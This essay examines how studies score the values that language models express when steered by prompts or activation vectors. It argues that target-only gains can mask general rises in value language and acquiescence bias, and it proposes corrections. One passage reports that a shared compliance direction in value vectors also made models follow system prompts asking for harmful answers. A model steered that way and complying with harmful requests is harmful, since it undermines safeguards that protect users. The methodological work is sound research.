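# Correcting for response style when scoring the values that language models express

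## Values, steering and response style

Value expression is the degree to which a language model's answers endorse or appeal to a given value, such as tradition, security or achievement. Researchers try to change it by steering, or altering the model's behaviour at the time of use, either with an instruction in the prompt or by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. They then score the answers for the value, and the score usually rises. But it is hard to tell whether the model now ranks that value above others or only uses more value-laden language of every kind. Psychologists encountered the same ambiguity in people who rate nearly everything on a questionnaire as important.

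In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) had an open model, Wizard-Vicuna-13B, write the next turn of 1,000 short everyday dialogues under two prompts. One prompt asked only for a short response, and the other also asked that it align with a named value. A classifier then checked for the value in the end of each dialogue together with the new reply. When the named value was tradition, the number of texts showing it rose from 511 to 811. The score for tradition, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises replies that lose or lack the value, rose from 0.54 to 0.83. Scores for the other nine values also rose, by between 0.10 for conformity and 0.46 for self-direction.

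However, Abbo and Belpaeme tested each prompt only on its own value. They did not check how the tradition replies scored on hedonism or power, and they leave the effect of maximising one value on all the others to further work. In the 300 extra texts, the model may have put tradition first, or it may have started to moralise generally, with tradition as one theme among several. Steering evaluations typically aim at one value and report the result for that value alone, according to *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026).

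### Ten values on a circle

The list of values in that experiment comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Most work on value steering uses his theory, which derives ten basic values from three things that every human group has to manage: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival of the group. The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so security, at the bottom, is next to power, at the top.

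| Value | Goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards of competence | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
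| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one deals with regularly | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |

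Neighbouring values on the circle have similar motives, and the further apart two values lie, the more pursuing one interferes with pursuing the other. Tradition and conformity both involve submitting to outside expectations, and Schwartz (2022) puts them in a single wedge, with tradition at the outer edge because it conflicts more strongly with the values across the circle, chiefly stimulation and hedonism. Seeking novelty tends to erode old customs. On the other axis, power and achievement oppose universalism and benevolence, since pursuing one's own success leaves less room for helping others.

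The number of values is partly a matter of convenience. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) treats the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many values as they find useful, and a later version of the theory has 19. Abootorabi and colleagues work with 20. The order of the values around the circle matters more than their number, because it yields predictions. For example, someone who comes to care more about tradition should also come to care somewhat more about conformity and security, and less about stimulation.

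Schwartz's theory treats values as priorities. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* defines values partly by the fact that people order them by importance relative to one another, and that this relative importance guides action. It guides action because almost any act serves some values and works against others. Going to church, for example, may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but go somewhat against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. People do pursue competing values, but at different times and through different acts.

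Suppose two people both rate tradition 5 out of 6, but one rates every other value 5 or 6 and the other rates none of them above 3. According to the theory, the second person should favour tradition far more often when making decisions, even though their tradition scores are identical. The same applies to a model when a user asks whether to skip a family ceremony for a once-only trip, because its advice can speak warmly of both but must favour one.

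### Three ways to score a model

The most direct way to measure the values a model expresses is to give it a questionnaire written for people. The usual one is the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which Schwartz designed to be easier than an earlier survey built on abstract terms. Each item describes what matters to a person, and the respondent says how similar they are to that person, choosing among six answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The European Social Survey introduced a new 20-item version with its twelfth round in 2025–26. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) gives the new version's tradition item as "It is important to this person to follow traditions", with a second sentence explaining that these might come from culture, family or religion.

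The score for a value is the mean of the ratings on its items. The direction of the scale varies. In the documentation at GESIS, a German social-science institute, 1 means "very much like me", while Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, code that answer as 6. All twenty items in the new version begin with "It is important to this person", and none describes somebody who is indifferent to a value. A respondent who leans toward "like me" for any reason will therefore score higher on every value.

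In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave several language models two longer versions of the questionnaire, with 40 and 57 items. They asked for answers in words and averaged over three phrasings of the instructions, because a model's answers to a fixed questionnaire can depend on how the prompt presents it.

A second way is to let the model write freely and then use a value detector, which is a classifier or judge model that identifies the values a text expresses. Abbo and Belpaeme's classifier assesses one value at a time, and on its validation set it was right about tradition in 73 per cent of cases. More recent work tends to use a general-purpose language model as the judge. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), the judge rates every response from 1 to 6 on all 19 values. Its instructions are to rate only the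 recommendations and reasoning in the text and to ignore mentions of a value's name. That precaution makes sense when the steering prompt has just named the value.

The third way is to make the model choose. Abootorabi and colleagues show it a question with two answers and count how often it selects the one that fits the value. The other answer is value-neutral, so the model can pick the traditional answer without giving up any stimulation or hedonism. Han and colleagues wrote dilemmas that set two values directly against each other, which comes closer to the trade-offs in Schwartz's theory. But their models answered in free text, and a judge model compared each steered answer with the unsteered one, so the scores still depend on how the text is interpreted.

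### Two ways to steer

Steering by prompt needs no access to the model's internals. The instruction may be in the user's message, as in Abbo and Belpaeme's experiment, or in the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. One of Han and colleagues' system prompts gives the model a profile that says it values stimulation, and defines stimulation in terms of excitement, novelty and challenge. They used five templates, with 100 variants of each, so that the results would not depend on one wording. A prompt of this kind gives the model both a goal and a vocabulary, and a scorer may respond to either.

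Steering by activation vector works on the numbers that a model computes while it processes text. At every layer the model holds a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word); in one of Han and colleagues' models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the list has 3,584 entries. To find a vector for tradition, they collect the model's responses to real user queries and have a judge model sort them into those that express tradition and those that do not. They average the activations within each response, then within each set, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the vector v. During later use they add a multiple of it to the activations a at one chosen layer, at every token:

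a* = a + αv

Here a* is the steered activation and α sets the strength. A larger α raises the questionnaire score but damages the model's general competence, so Han and colleagues chose the largest value that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by fewer than five points. That value was 4 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At that strength, steering with vectors taken from prompted responses raised English questionnaire scores by 2.44 points on the six-point scale, averaged over the ten values.

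The content of such a vector depends on the contrast that produced it. If the responses without tradition are mostly bland ones that express no value, subtracting them leaves a direction that mixes tradition with whatever distinguishes value-laden prose from neutral prose. Abootorabi and colleagues build their 20 vectors from pairs of this sort, contrasting a value-aligned answer with a neutral one. Before comparing the vectors' directions, they subtract the average of all 20, which removes what the vectors have in common. The remainder carries some structure specific to each value. With their best method, similarity between vectors correlates with closeness on Schwartz's circle at 0.51 in a model without instruction training and at 0.33 in the instruction-trained version.

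Han and colleagues found another kind of shared component. For each value, they took the vector derived from prompted responses and subtracted the one derived from unprompted responses. The ten differences pointed in noticeably similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 unrelated ones). They interpret the common direction as general compliance with instructions. The evidence for this is fairly strong, since steering along it also made models much more likely to follow system prompts that called for harmful answers, a task unrelated to the ten values. So a vector named after one value can contain a good deal that isn't specific to that value.

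### What a score is made of

A response style is a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the content of the question. The most familiar kind is acquiescence, which means agreeing with statements regardless of what they say. In his own surveys, Schwartz found that some respondents call most values highly important, others keep to the middle of the scale, and others rate only a few values highly. The effect was sizeable in five samples that Borg and Bardi analysed, where the main pattern of difference between respondents matched their average ratings almost perfectly and accounted for 27 to 46 per cent of the variation in their value ratings.

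This suggests splitting any value score into three parts:

observed score = elevation + relative priority + error

Elevation is the average score over all the values measured for one respondent or one experimental condition. Relative priority is how far a value truly stands above or below that average. Error is everything else, such as the effect of an oddly worded item, chance variation between replies or a detector's mistakes. Elevation describes the level of the scores and does not imply a cause. It may come from a response style, but Borg and Bardi argue that in people it can also reflect a real difference, because some people may be guided more by values in general than others are.

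A target gain is the steered score minus the unsteered score for the value targeted by the steering. It splits in the same way, into changes in elevation, relative priority and error. The table shows an invented case with ten values and no error, in which tradition rises by 1.5 points for two different reasons.

| Condition | Tradition | Mean of the other nine | Elevation | Tradition relative to elevation |
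|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | −0.9 |
| Steered, everything rises | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.4 | −0.9 |
| Steered, only tradition rises | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.05 | +0.45 |

The second row shows a general rise. All the values have gone up together, tradition is still below the rest, and the scores give no reason to think the model would now choose tradition where it previously chose stimulation. The third row shows a priority shift. Tradition has moved from below the average to above it, and if the theory's interpretation of the scores is right, the model should start to choose tradition in some conflicts where it previously chose another value. Elevation also rises slightly in this row, because tradition is one of the ten values in the average. The tradition score rises by 1.5 in both rows, so that column alone can't distinguish the two changes, and a real result could easily combine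 them.

Scores for the nine off-target values can distinguish a priority shift from a general rise. A rise in conformity or security does little to distinguish them, because the circle predicts that both should partly follow tradition. Stimulation and hedonism, on the opposite side of the circle, are more informative because they should stay level or fall under a priority shift but rise with everything else under a general rise. Abbo and Belpaeme's classifier can test for any of the ten values, so running it nine more times on the same 1,000 tradition replies would have supplied the missing scores.

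## What a target-only gain counts

The rise in the tradition score from 0.54 to 0.83 is a target-only gain, meaning a target gain reported without scores for any other value. Abbo and Belpaeme compute the score from counts of dialogues. They publish those counts for all ten values, so readers can break the score into its parts and see some of what it leaves out.

### From four counts to one score

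The value detector checks each dialogue twice for a given value. The first check covers the last two turns of the original dialogue, both written by people. The second covers the last original turn and the model's reply. The two results place each dialogue in one of four groups. The table gives the size of each group for benevolence under the baseline prompt, which asks only for a short response.

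| Group | Value found before the reply | Value found after the reply | Dialogues | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | No | Yes | 261 | 1 |
| Retains | Yes | Yes | 318 | 1 |
| Losses | Yes | No | 55 | −1 |
| Neutrals | No | No | 366 | −0.5 |

Abbo and Belpaeme chose the weights by hand. They treat gaining a value and retaining it as equally successful. A neutral dialogue costs less than a loss because some values don't fit some conversations, especially when the reply is short. The raw score for benevolence is then

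S = 261 + 318 − 55 − (0.5 × 366) = 341

The next step puts this on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest possible raw score is 1,000, when the detector finds the value after every reply. The lowest depends on the dialogues. Benevolence was present in 373 of them at the start and absent from the other 627, so the worst outcome is 373 losses and 627 neutrals, which comes to −686.5. The normalised score is the distance from that worst outcome as a share of the whole range:

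(341 + 686.5) / (1,000 + 686.5) = 0.61

When the prompt names benevolence, the counts become 418 gains, 361 retains, 12 losses and 209 neutrals, and the score rises to 0.80. The average score over the ten values is 0.57 under the baseline prompt and 0.83 under the prompts that name a value.

The formula is simpler than it looks. Every dialogue that starts with the value either retains or loses it, and every dialogue that starts without it either gains it or stays neutral. Putting those sums into the formula makes the losses and neutrals cancel out:

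normalised score = (1.5 × gains + 2 × retains) / (1.5 × dialogues that start without the value + 2 × dialogues that start with it)

The score is a weighted detection rate for one value. It is 0 if the detector never finds the value after the reply and 1 if it always does. A retained value counts a third more than a gained one, although their raw weights are equal.

Values that are common in the dialogues tend to score higher, because the detector finds a value after the reply more often when the dialogue already showed it. This distorts comparisons between values, so Abbo and Belpaeme aren't quite right to describe their measure as unbiased by the initial distribution of values in the dataset. Under the baseline prompt, universalism scores 0.81 and benevolence 0.61, and they take differences of this kind as a sign that the model favours certain values. But 598 dialogues showed universalism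 before the model wrote anything. If 598 had also shown benevolence, and the model had kept and added it at the same rates as before, benevolence would have scored 0.71, so half of the gap comes from the dialogues. The problem mostly disappears when comparing two prompts for the same value on the same dialogues, which is how Abbo and Belpaeme get their main result.

### One score for each set of replies

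Naming a value in the prompt produces 1,000 replies for each of the ten values, and each set of replies has a score only for the value named. In a transfer matrix, a table with one row per steered value and one column per scored value, these scores would fill the diagonal and leave the other 90 cells empty.

A model that moralised about everything in response to any value word could produce the same diagonal as one that kept to the named value, but it would have to be rather extreme. When the prompt names a value, the detector finds that value in 8,184 of 10,000 replies. To match that with the same all-purpose reply for every value, the model would need to express an average of about 8.2 of the ten values per reply, including several that the theory places on opposite sides of the circle. Some of the gain is therefore probably specific to the named value, but we can't tell how much from these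 counts. The amount matters in practice, since *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) found that interventions with similar target gains can differ considerably in how they move the other values.

### A rise with no value named

Unlike the value-prompt results, the baseline results include ten scores for the same replies. The baseline prompt doesn't mention any value, and Abbo and Belpaeme ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next token. Each dialogue should therefore get the same baseline reply, whichever value the detector looks for. Adding gains and retains gives the number of texts in which the detector finds each value after that reply. They do not report these sums, so the last three columns below are calculated from their published counts.

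| Value | Original dialogue | After a reply, no value named | Change | After a reply, this value named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 373 | 579 | +206 | 779 |
| Universalism | 598 | 789 | +191 | 925 |
| Self-direction | 310 | 367 | +57 | 842 |
| Stimulation | 531 | 657 | +126 | 809 |
| Hedonism | 408 | 468 | +60 | 847 |
| Achievement | 411 | 535 | +124 | 925 |
| Power | 453 | 616 | +163 | 856 |
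| Security | 321 | 529 | +208 | 876 |
| Conformity | 249 | 412 | +163 | 514 |
| Tradition | 303 | 511 | +208 | 811 |
| **Total** | **3,957** | **5,463** | **+1,506** | **8,184** |

Detections of all ten values rise, though nobody asked for any of them. Each of the 1,000 texts can show up to ten values, and total detections rise from 3,957 to 5,463 out of a possible 10,000, or from about 4.0 to 5.5 values per text.

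The increase looks like a general rise. Power goes up by 163, and its opposites, universalism and benevolence, also go up. Tradition goes up by 208 and its opposite, stimulation, by 126. If priorities had shifted, one side of each pair should have stayed level or fallen. Self-direction and hedonism gain much less than security, so there may also be some reordering. But the values gain about 151 detections on average, nearly three quarters of tradition's gain.

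Abbo and Belpaeme's main result already accounts for this because they subtract the baseline score from the score under the value prompt, so the 0.26 improvement comes on top of the general rise in the table. The table shows that the count for a value can rise by a fifth of all texts without any instruction that favours it. A study that compared steered replies directly with the original dialogues would attribute all 508 extra tradition texts to steering, although 208 of them appear without it.

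### Longer replies and a generous detector

The texts before and after the model's reply differ in length, among other things, so a gain doesn't by itself show that the model writes more value-laden text than people do. The documentation for Amazon Alexa AI's *Commonsense-Dialogues Dataset*, the source of the dialogues, gives an average of 12.4 words per turn, so two human turns come to about 25 words. The model could write up to 256 tokens, and although the prompt asked for a short response, Abbo and Belpaeme do not report how long the replies were. A reply of 40 words would already double the amount of text, and a longer text has more room for every value.

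This effect may be limited, because the sample code on the detector's page at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, cuts off the input after 128 tokens. If Abbo and Belpaeme kept that setting when they replicated the detector's setup, anything later in a long reply did not affect the counts.

The detector may also find too many values. It takes a text and the name of one value, and returns a number between −1 (against the value) and 1 (in favour). Abbo and Belpaeme count the value as present from 0.5 upwards. Since each value is checked separately, a text can be marked as expressing all ten. An average of four basic values in two lines of everyday chat seems high. Other detectors also assign many labels. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) checked their training texts with two language models, which marked an average of 5.3 and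 4.7 labels per text out of 16.

A detector that reports values too readily would produce high counts both before and after the reply. This bias alone would raise the count only if it were stronger for the model's writing than for people's, and there are reasons to think it could be. The detector was trained on *ValueNet* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a set of short descriptions of social situations collected by searching for words associated with each value. The descriptions average 12 tokens, so the detector was scoring longer texts than those it was trained on even before the model added anything. Annotators labelled each situation as supporting a value, going against it or unrelated to it, and Abbo and Belpaeme merge the last two labels into "absent". If a warm reply replaces a complaint, several values may switch from "against" to "in favour" at once, and the count would treat this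 as new value expression.

Random mistakes by the detector are a less likely explanation, although it makes many. On test data it reached an F1 score of 0.66, where F1 combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. Its accuracy ranged from 0.51 for security to 0.82 for conformity. If nothing had changed and the detector erred only at random, about as many dialogues would lose a value as gain one. Across the ten values, there are 2,241 gains and 735 losses. Even for self-direction, where the two counts are closest, there are 175 gains and 118 losses, and chance would produce a difference that large roughly once in a thousand attempts.

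A better comparison would hold back the last human turn of each dialogue, have the model write its own version, cut both versions to equal length, and run the detector on each. Both would then have the same length and position in the conversation, so the comparison would show whether the extra values come from the model at all.

Subtracting the baseline removes these effects only to the extent that both prompts share them. A model prompted to express a value may well write more, or more warmly, than one prompted only to respond. Length can also vary greatly with the steering method. In *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), outputs from one method of activation steering were on average three times as long as those from another. Abbo and Belpaeme's baseline contains no instruction to express values, so removing such effects from the target gain would require a generic-values control,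 a prompt with an instruction to give value-laden replies that doesn't name a value.

### Success in activation steering

Work on activation vectors also uses target-only measures, such as the control success rate. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this rate to evaluate a method called ConVA. For each value, GPT-4o writes 100 pairs of texts. The two texts in a pair describe much the same situation but express opposite stances on the value. A simple classifier learns to separate the two kinds of text by the model's activations, and the direction that separates them becomes the value vector. To steer the model, ConVA adds the smallest multiple of this vector that makes the classifier assign a high probability to the value being present. A separate detector switches the steering off for questions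 unrelated to the value.

Building the vector this way should help prevent a general rise. Both texts in a pair take a stance on the value, so general value-laden language should largely cancel out.

To measure success, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 questions per value, each with one action that fits the value and another that doesn't. One example is whether to celebrate traditional holidays even if it means neglecting more personal or modern celebrations. The steered model answers in free text. GPT-4o then receives the target value's definition, the question and the answer, and gives a yes or no verdict on whether the answer leans toward the option that is high in that value. The control success rate is the share of yes verdicts.

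Three labellers judged 100 answers from Llama-2-7b-chat for each method, and their majority view matched GPT-4o's verdict in 94 per cent of cases. They found ConVA successful in 79 to 87 per cent of answers, compared with 30 to 43 per cent for a prompt that told the model it had a high level of the value.

The measure comes closer to measuring priorities than a detection count does, because each question contains a conflict. The unsteered model typically answers the holiday question by calling it a personal decision and listing pros and cons. A detector might find tradition in that answer, but a judge who follows the instructions should say no, since the answer does not favour either side. A steered answer that praised tradition and novelty equally should fail for the same reason.

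However, the judge scores only the target value. Its instructions don't name the competing values, which appear only in the wording of the question. In the achievement questions, the competing value may be health, family, ethical principles, creative fulfilment or a stable income. A high success rate for achievement therefore doesn't show which other values weakened, or whether any did outside these questions. The steering test used by Zheng and colleagues, who build on ConVA's method, also checks only whether the response reflects the requested value.

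Jin and colleagues' measurements suggest that the omission could matter. In one layer of Llama-2-7b-chat, the vectors for some opposing values, such as security and self-direction, point in similar directions. Adding the security vector might therefore also push the model toward self-direction. They had ten vectors and ten sets of questions, so they could have tested this by adding the security vector and asking the self-direction questions, but they report each vector's success only on its own set. They do list their focus on single values as a limitation.

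A model may also get a yes verdict without really weighing the options. ConVA's answer to the holiday question describes traditional holidays as a source of joy and connection that it is important to honour, but doesn't mention the modern celebrations that the user might have to neglect. The answer clearly leans toward tradition, so it is reasonable to count it as a success. But the model previously refused to take a side, so its endorsement of the option in the question doesn't show that it switched from preferring novelty to preferring tradition.

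The wording of the questions makes this harder to interpret. Some questions offer two alternatives, such as spending a bonus on a luxurious holiday or saving it for a child's education. Others propose one course of action and ask whether to take it. All ten achievement questions that Jin and colleagues print as examples have this form, and each proposes the ambitious option. One asks whether Jacob should focus on becoming the top salesperson instead of mentoring new employees. A model that agreed with every proposal would succeed on all ten, regardless of its attitude to achievement.

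## Agreement regardless of content, in people and in language models

A model that agreed with every proposal in the achievement questions would show acquiescence, or agreement regardless of content. Psychologists have studied this habit in people since at least the 1940s. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick that the effect is around 10 per cent. Researchers can detect it by asking about both a statement and its opposite. In ten such studies, an average of 52 per cent of people agreed with a statement but only 42 per cent disagreed with its opposite, although the two shares should be equal.

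Some people may acquiesce because they are agreeable or don't want to contradict whoever wrote the questionnaire. Others may be saving effort. According to *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, people automatically accept a statement as they read it, and rejecting it takes a second step, which they may skip if they lack the ability or motivation. This fits the finding that people acquiesce more when they are tired or the questions are hard. It also fits a result from *The Developmental Psychometrics of Big Five Self-Reports*, in which Soto, John and colleagues (2008) analysed personality questionnaires from 230,047 people aged 10 to 20 and found that acquiescence varied twice as much among the 10-year-olds as among the 20-year-olds. Some respondents consistently disagree instead.

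### What it does to correlations

Suppose each respondent adds a personal amount b to every answer, positive for those who tend to agree and negative for those who tend to disagree. If b is unrelated to what the respondent really thinks, the covariance between any two items becomes

observed covariance = true covariance + variance of b

The extra term is never negative, so it raises every correlation. Suppose two items each have a true variance of 1 and b has a variance of 0.25. A true correlation of 0.4 then appears as 0.52, zero as 0.2, and −0.4 as −0.12. In a value questionnaire, this would make tradition and stimulation look much less opposed than they are.

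Soto and colleagues saw this distortion in their data. Their questionnaire measures the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits, so an analysis of the answers should have found five main patterns. Even among the 20-year-olds, it also found a smaller sixth pattern, on which 38 of the 44 items pointed the same way regardless of their content. The sixth pattern disappeared after a correction for acquiescence.

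Correlations change only if respondents differ in b. If everyone adds the same amount, only the averages move. Similarly, acquiescence distorts the target gain only if steering changes acquiescence. If a model adds half a point to every answer, steered or not, its scores are wrong, but its target gain is still correct because the half point cancels in the subtraction. Steering could easily change acquiescence, though, since telling a model in a prompt what it values may also make it more likely to say that any description fits.

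### Pairing each statement with its opposite

The standard remedy is to include reversed items, which describe the low end of a trait. *True or False?* (Primi, De Fruyt and colleagues, 2019) gives the pair "I like artistic activities" and "I find art boring and useless", each answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone who agrees with the first should disagree with the second to a similar extent, so the two answers should average 3, the midpoint. The table shows three invented respondents.

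| Respondent | Likes artistic activities | Finds art boring | Average | Acquiescence | Corrected interest in art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Clara | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 4 |

Anna's answers average one point above the midpoint, so her acquiescence is +1. Subtracting it from both answers turns 5 and 3 into 4 and 2, the same as Ben's. Clara tends to disagree, and the correction raises her answers to 4 and 2 as well. The three differ only in how readily they agree, although on the positive item alone their interest in art seems to differ by up to two points.

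Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the same calculation in general form. With m for the midpoint, F for the average answer to the positive items and R for the average answer to the reversed ones:

trait = m + (F − R) / 2

acquiescence = (F + R) / 2 − m

A single pair is a poor measure of acquiescence, because a person can sincerely enjoy painting and be bored by museums. Soto and colleagues therefore averaged over 16 pairs. They left out the questionnaire's other 12 items because the full set of 44 has more positive items than reversed ones, so averaging over all of them would have mixed acquiescence with personality.

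Researchers can then subtract the index from each answer or enter it as a covariate, which removes the part of the scores it predicts. Soto and colleagues got virtually identical results from these two methods and a third, which also equalises the spread of each person's answers. Researchers can also model acquiescence as a method factor, an unobserved variable that pushes answers to all the items in the same direction, whatever trait the items measure. If a scale has equal numbers of positive and reversed items, its total score needs no further correction because acquiescence raises and lowers it equally, so its effects cancel out. Analyses of single items still need the factor, and in *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* adding it substantially improved the model's fit. But a better fit doesn't guarantee more accurate scores for individual respondents, as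 the title of *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* indicates.

Balancing a scale cancels acquiescence only if reversed items attract as much of it as positive ones. *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls this improbable, especially when the reversed items contain a negation, and concludes that balancing is unlikely to remove acquiescence completely. Some psychologists would drop reversed items altogether, because they are harder to understand and often correlate poorly with the rest of the scale. Primi and colleagues reply that acquiescence may cause the poor correlations, and they recommend writing reversed items with antonyms so that respondents don't have to process a negation.

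Their own data support them. They gave 12,987 students in the Brazilian state of São Paulo a questionnaire on social and emotional skills, with three positive and three reversed items for each skill, and compared the answers with scores on language and maths tests. Scales made only of reversed items predicted the test scores almost twice as well as those made only of positive items, probably because students who agree with everything tend to do worse on tests. Agreeing raises their scores on the positive items, which hides part of the link between skills and test results, and lowers their scores on the reversed items, which exaggerates the link. After correction for acquiescence, the two kinds of scale became more alike.

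### Questionnaires with no opposites

Schwartz's value questionnaires have no reversed items, so this correction can't be applied to them. If Anna, Ben and Clara had answered only the positive item, they would have scored 5, 4 and 3, and the data would not show that they are equally interested in art. Adding more positive items would not help, because each answer would still be the sum of the trait and the acquiescence. It would even make the scores look better than they are, because acquiescence makes answers to positive items correlate and so raises the usual measures of reliability.

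Agreeing with both "I like artistic activities" and "I find art boring and useless" is a sign of acquiescence, but a person can find both stimulation and tradition important without contradicting themselves. Stimulation items therefore can't serve as reversed tradition items, even though the two values lie on opposite sides of the circle. Researchers usually use the respondent's average over all the values instead. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* advises using it as a covariate or subtracting it, although psychologists dispute whether that average reflects only response style.

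### Yes and no in language models

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of acquiescence in language models. It reworded 176 opinion-poll questions that offered two alternatives, such as whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak, as leading questions that began with phrases like "Wouldn't you agree". Nine models, from the generation of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, showed no consistent human-like pattern. Chat versions of Llama 2, which were trained on human feedback, reacted less than the base versions to the leading wording but tended to react more to typing errors, which don't affect people's answers. A model's answer may therefore shift after rewording for reasons unrelated to agreement.

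Braun objected that it isn't always clear what "yes" means in reply to "wouldn't you agree". He tested five newer models on 37,975 question variations in English, German and Polish. The models had to classify legal texts, for example by deciding whether a contract clause was valid or void. Each question appeared in a neutral wording that offered both options and in four yes/no wordings, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

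In English, replacing the choice between two options with a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31 to 203 per cent. In all but one model, "no" was still more common than the second option had been under the neutral wording, even when the question asked whether the model disagreed. Braun concluded that in English the models lean toward the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. This tendency would differ from both acquiescence and its opposite, a tendency to disagree. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

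The conclusion about "disagree" rests on a doubtful comparison. Someone who does not disagree that a clause is valid thinks it is valid, so the "no" answers should be compared with the number of times the model chose "valid" under the neutral wording. Braun compares them with the number of times it chose "void". All five models answered "no" less often than they chose "valid" under the neutral wording.

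The agree and disagree questions are a reversed pair, so the index from the previous table applies to them. A model with no lean would answer "no" half the time, averaged across the two. The percentages below come from Braun's published counts for the 3,394 English questions.

| Model | Second option, neutral wording | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Average "no" over the pair |
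|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 33 | 41 | 37 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20 | 58 | 22 | 40 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12 | 25 | 47 | 36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48 | 62 | 8 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 58 | 43 | 51 |

By this measure four of the models lean toward "yes", as people do, and GPT-4o is close to balanced. This isn't strong evidence of human-like acquiescence either, because Braun tried only one prompt per wording, and a model that misread "disagree" as "agree" would distort the index. The direction of the bias depends on the comparison. It also depends on the language, as Mistral's model averages 40 per cent "no" in English and 57 per cent in German.

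Questions with known answers offer a more direct test, because a model that doesn't favor either answer should do equally well whether the right answer is "yes" or "no". In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models 14,320 prompts about what follows from words such as "probably" and "might", including whether somebody who must be at the party will probably be there. They measured bias as accuracy when the right answer is "yes" minus accuracy when it is "no", so a model that always answers "yes" scores 1 and one that always answers "no" scores −1.

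Scores ranged from −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model to +0.84 for the smallest Qwen 3 model. Fifteen models leaned toward "yes" and fourteen toward "no". Related models sometimes leaned in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.25, while Qwen 3 scored −0.57 with 4 billion parameters, +0.28 with 8 billion and −0.39 with 14 billion. Only nine of the 29 models beat chance on both kinds of question.

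Even for a single model, the lean changed with the wording. Opus 4.7 answered "yes" 10 per cent of the time when asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", but 66 per cent of the time when asked whether the same conclusion was "not correct" or "not valid". Some of this difference may reflect a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question, since people might also hear "Is it not correct that…?" as an invitation to agree. Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and models that reason before answering may be less biased.

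### Personality items in both directions

Personality questionnaires are closer to values than legal clauses and logic puzzles are, and some of them are balanced. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an early study in which three models endorsed both items and their opposites, with a bias of up to 1.5 scale points.

In a much larger test, Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. For each trait, they correlated respondents' average answers to the positive items with their average answers to the reversed ones. The correlation should be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because a more anxious person agrees more with "I worry about things" and less with "I keep my cool". It should be positive if they differ mainly in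 how readily they agree. The correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models.

Under their model of the answers, response bias accounts for a share of the differences between respondents equal to (1 + correlation) / 2. For neuroticism, the correlation is −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so the share is 9 per cent in people and 84 per cent in models. Across the five traits, the share ranges from 9 to 16 per cent in people and from 81 to 90 per cent in models.

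These shares describe differences between models, so they don't mean that 84 per cent of any one model's answer is bias. If training has given all the models similar personalities, even a modest bias could account for most of the remaining differences between them. But the bias itself is sizeable. Five models gave the same number for all 300 items. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased than the open ones but still more biased than the average person.

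As in the logic questions, some models tended to agree and others to disagree. This counts against explaining the bias as a habit of pleasing the user, which should push all the models toward agreement. Each model's bias was fairly stable within one questionnaire but varied more between kinds of instrument. A correction estimated from a personality questionnaire may therefore be wrong for the same model on a value questionnaire.

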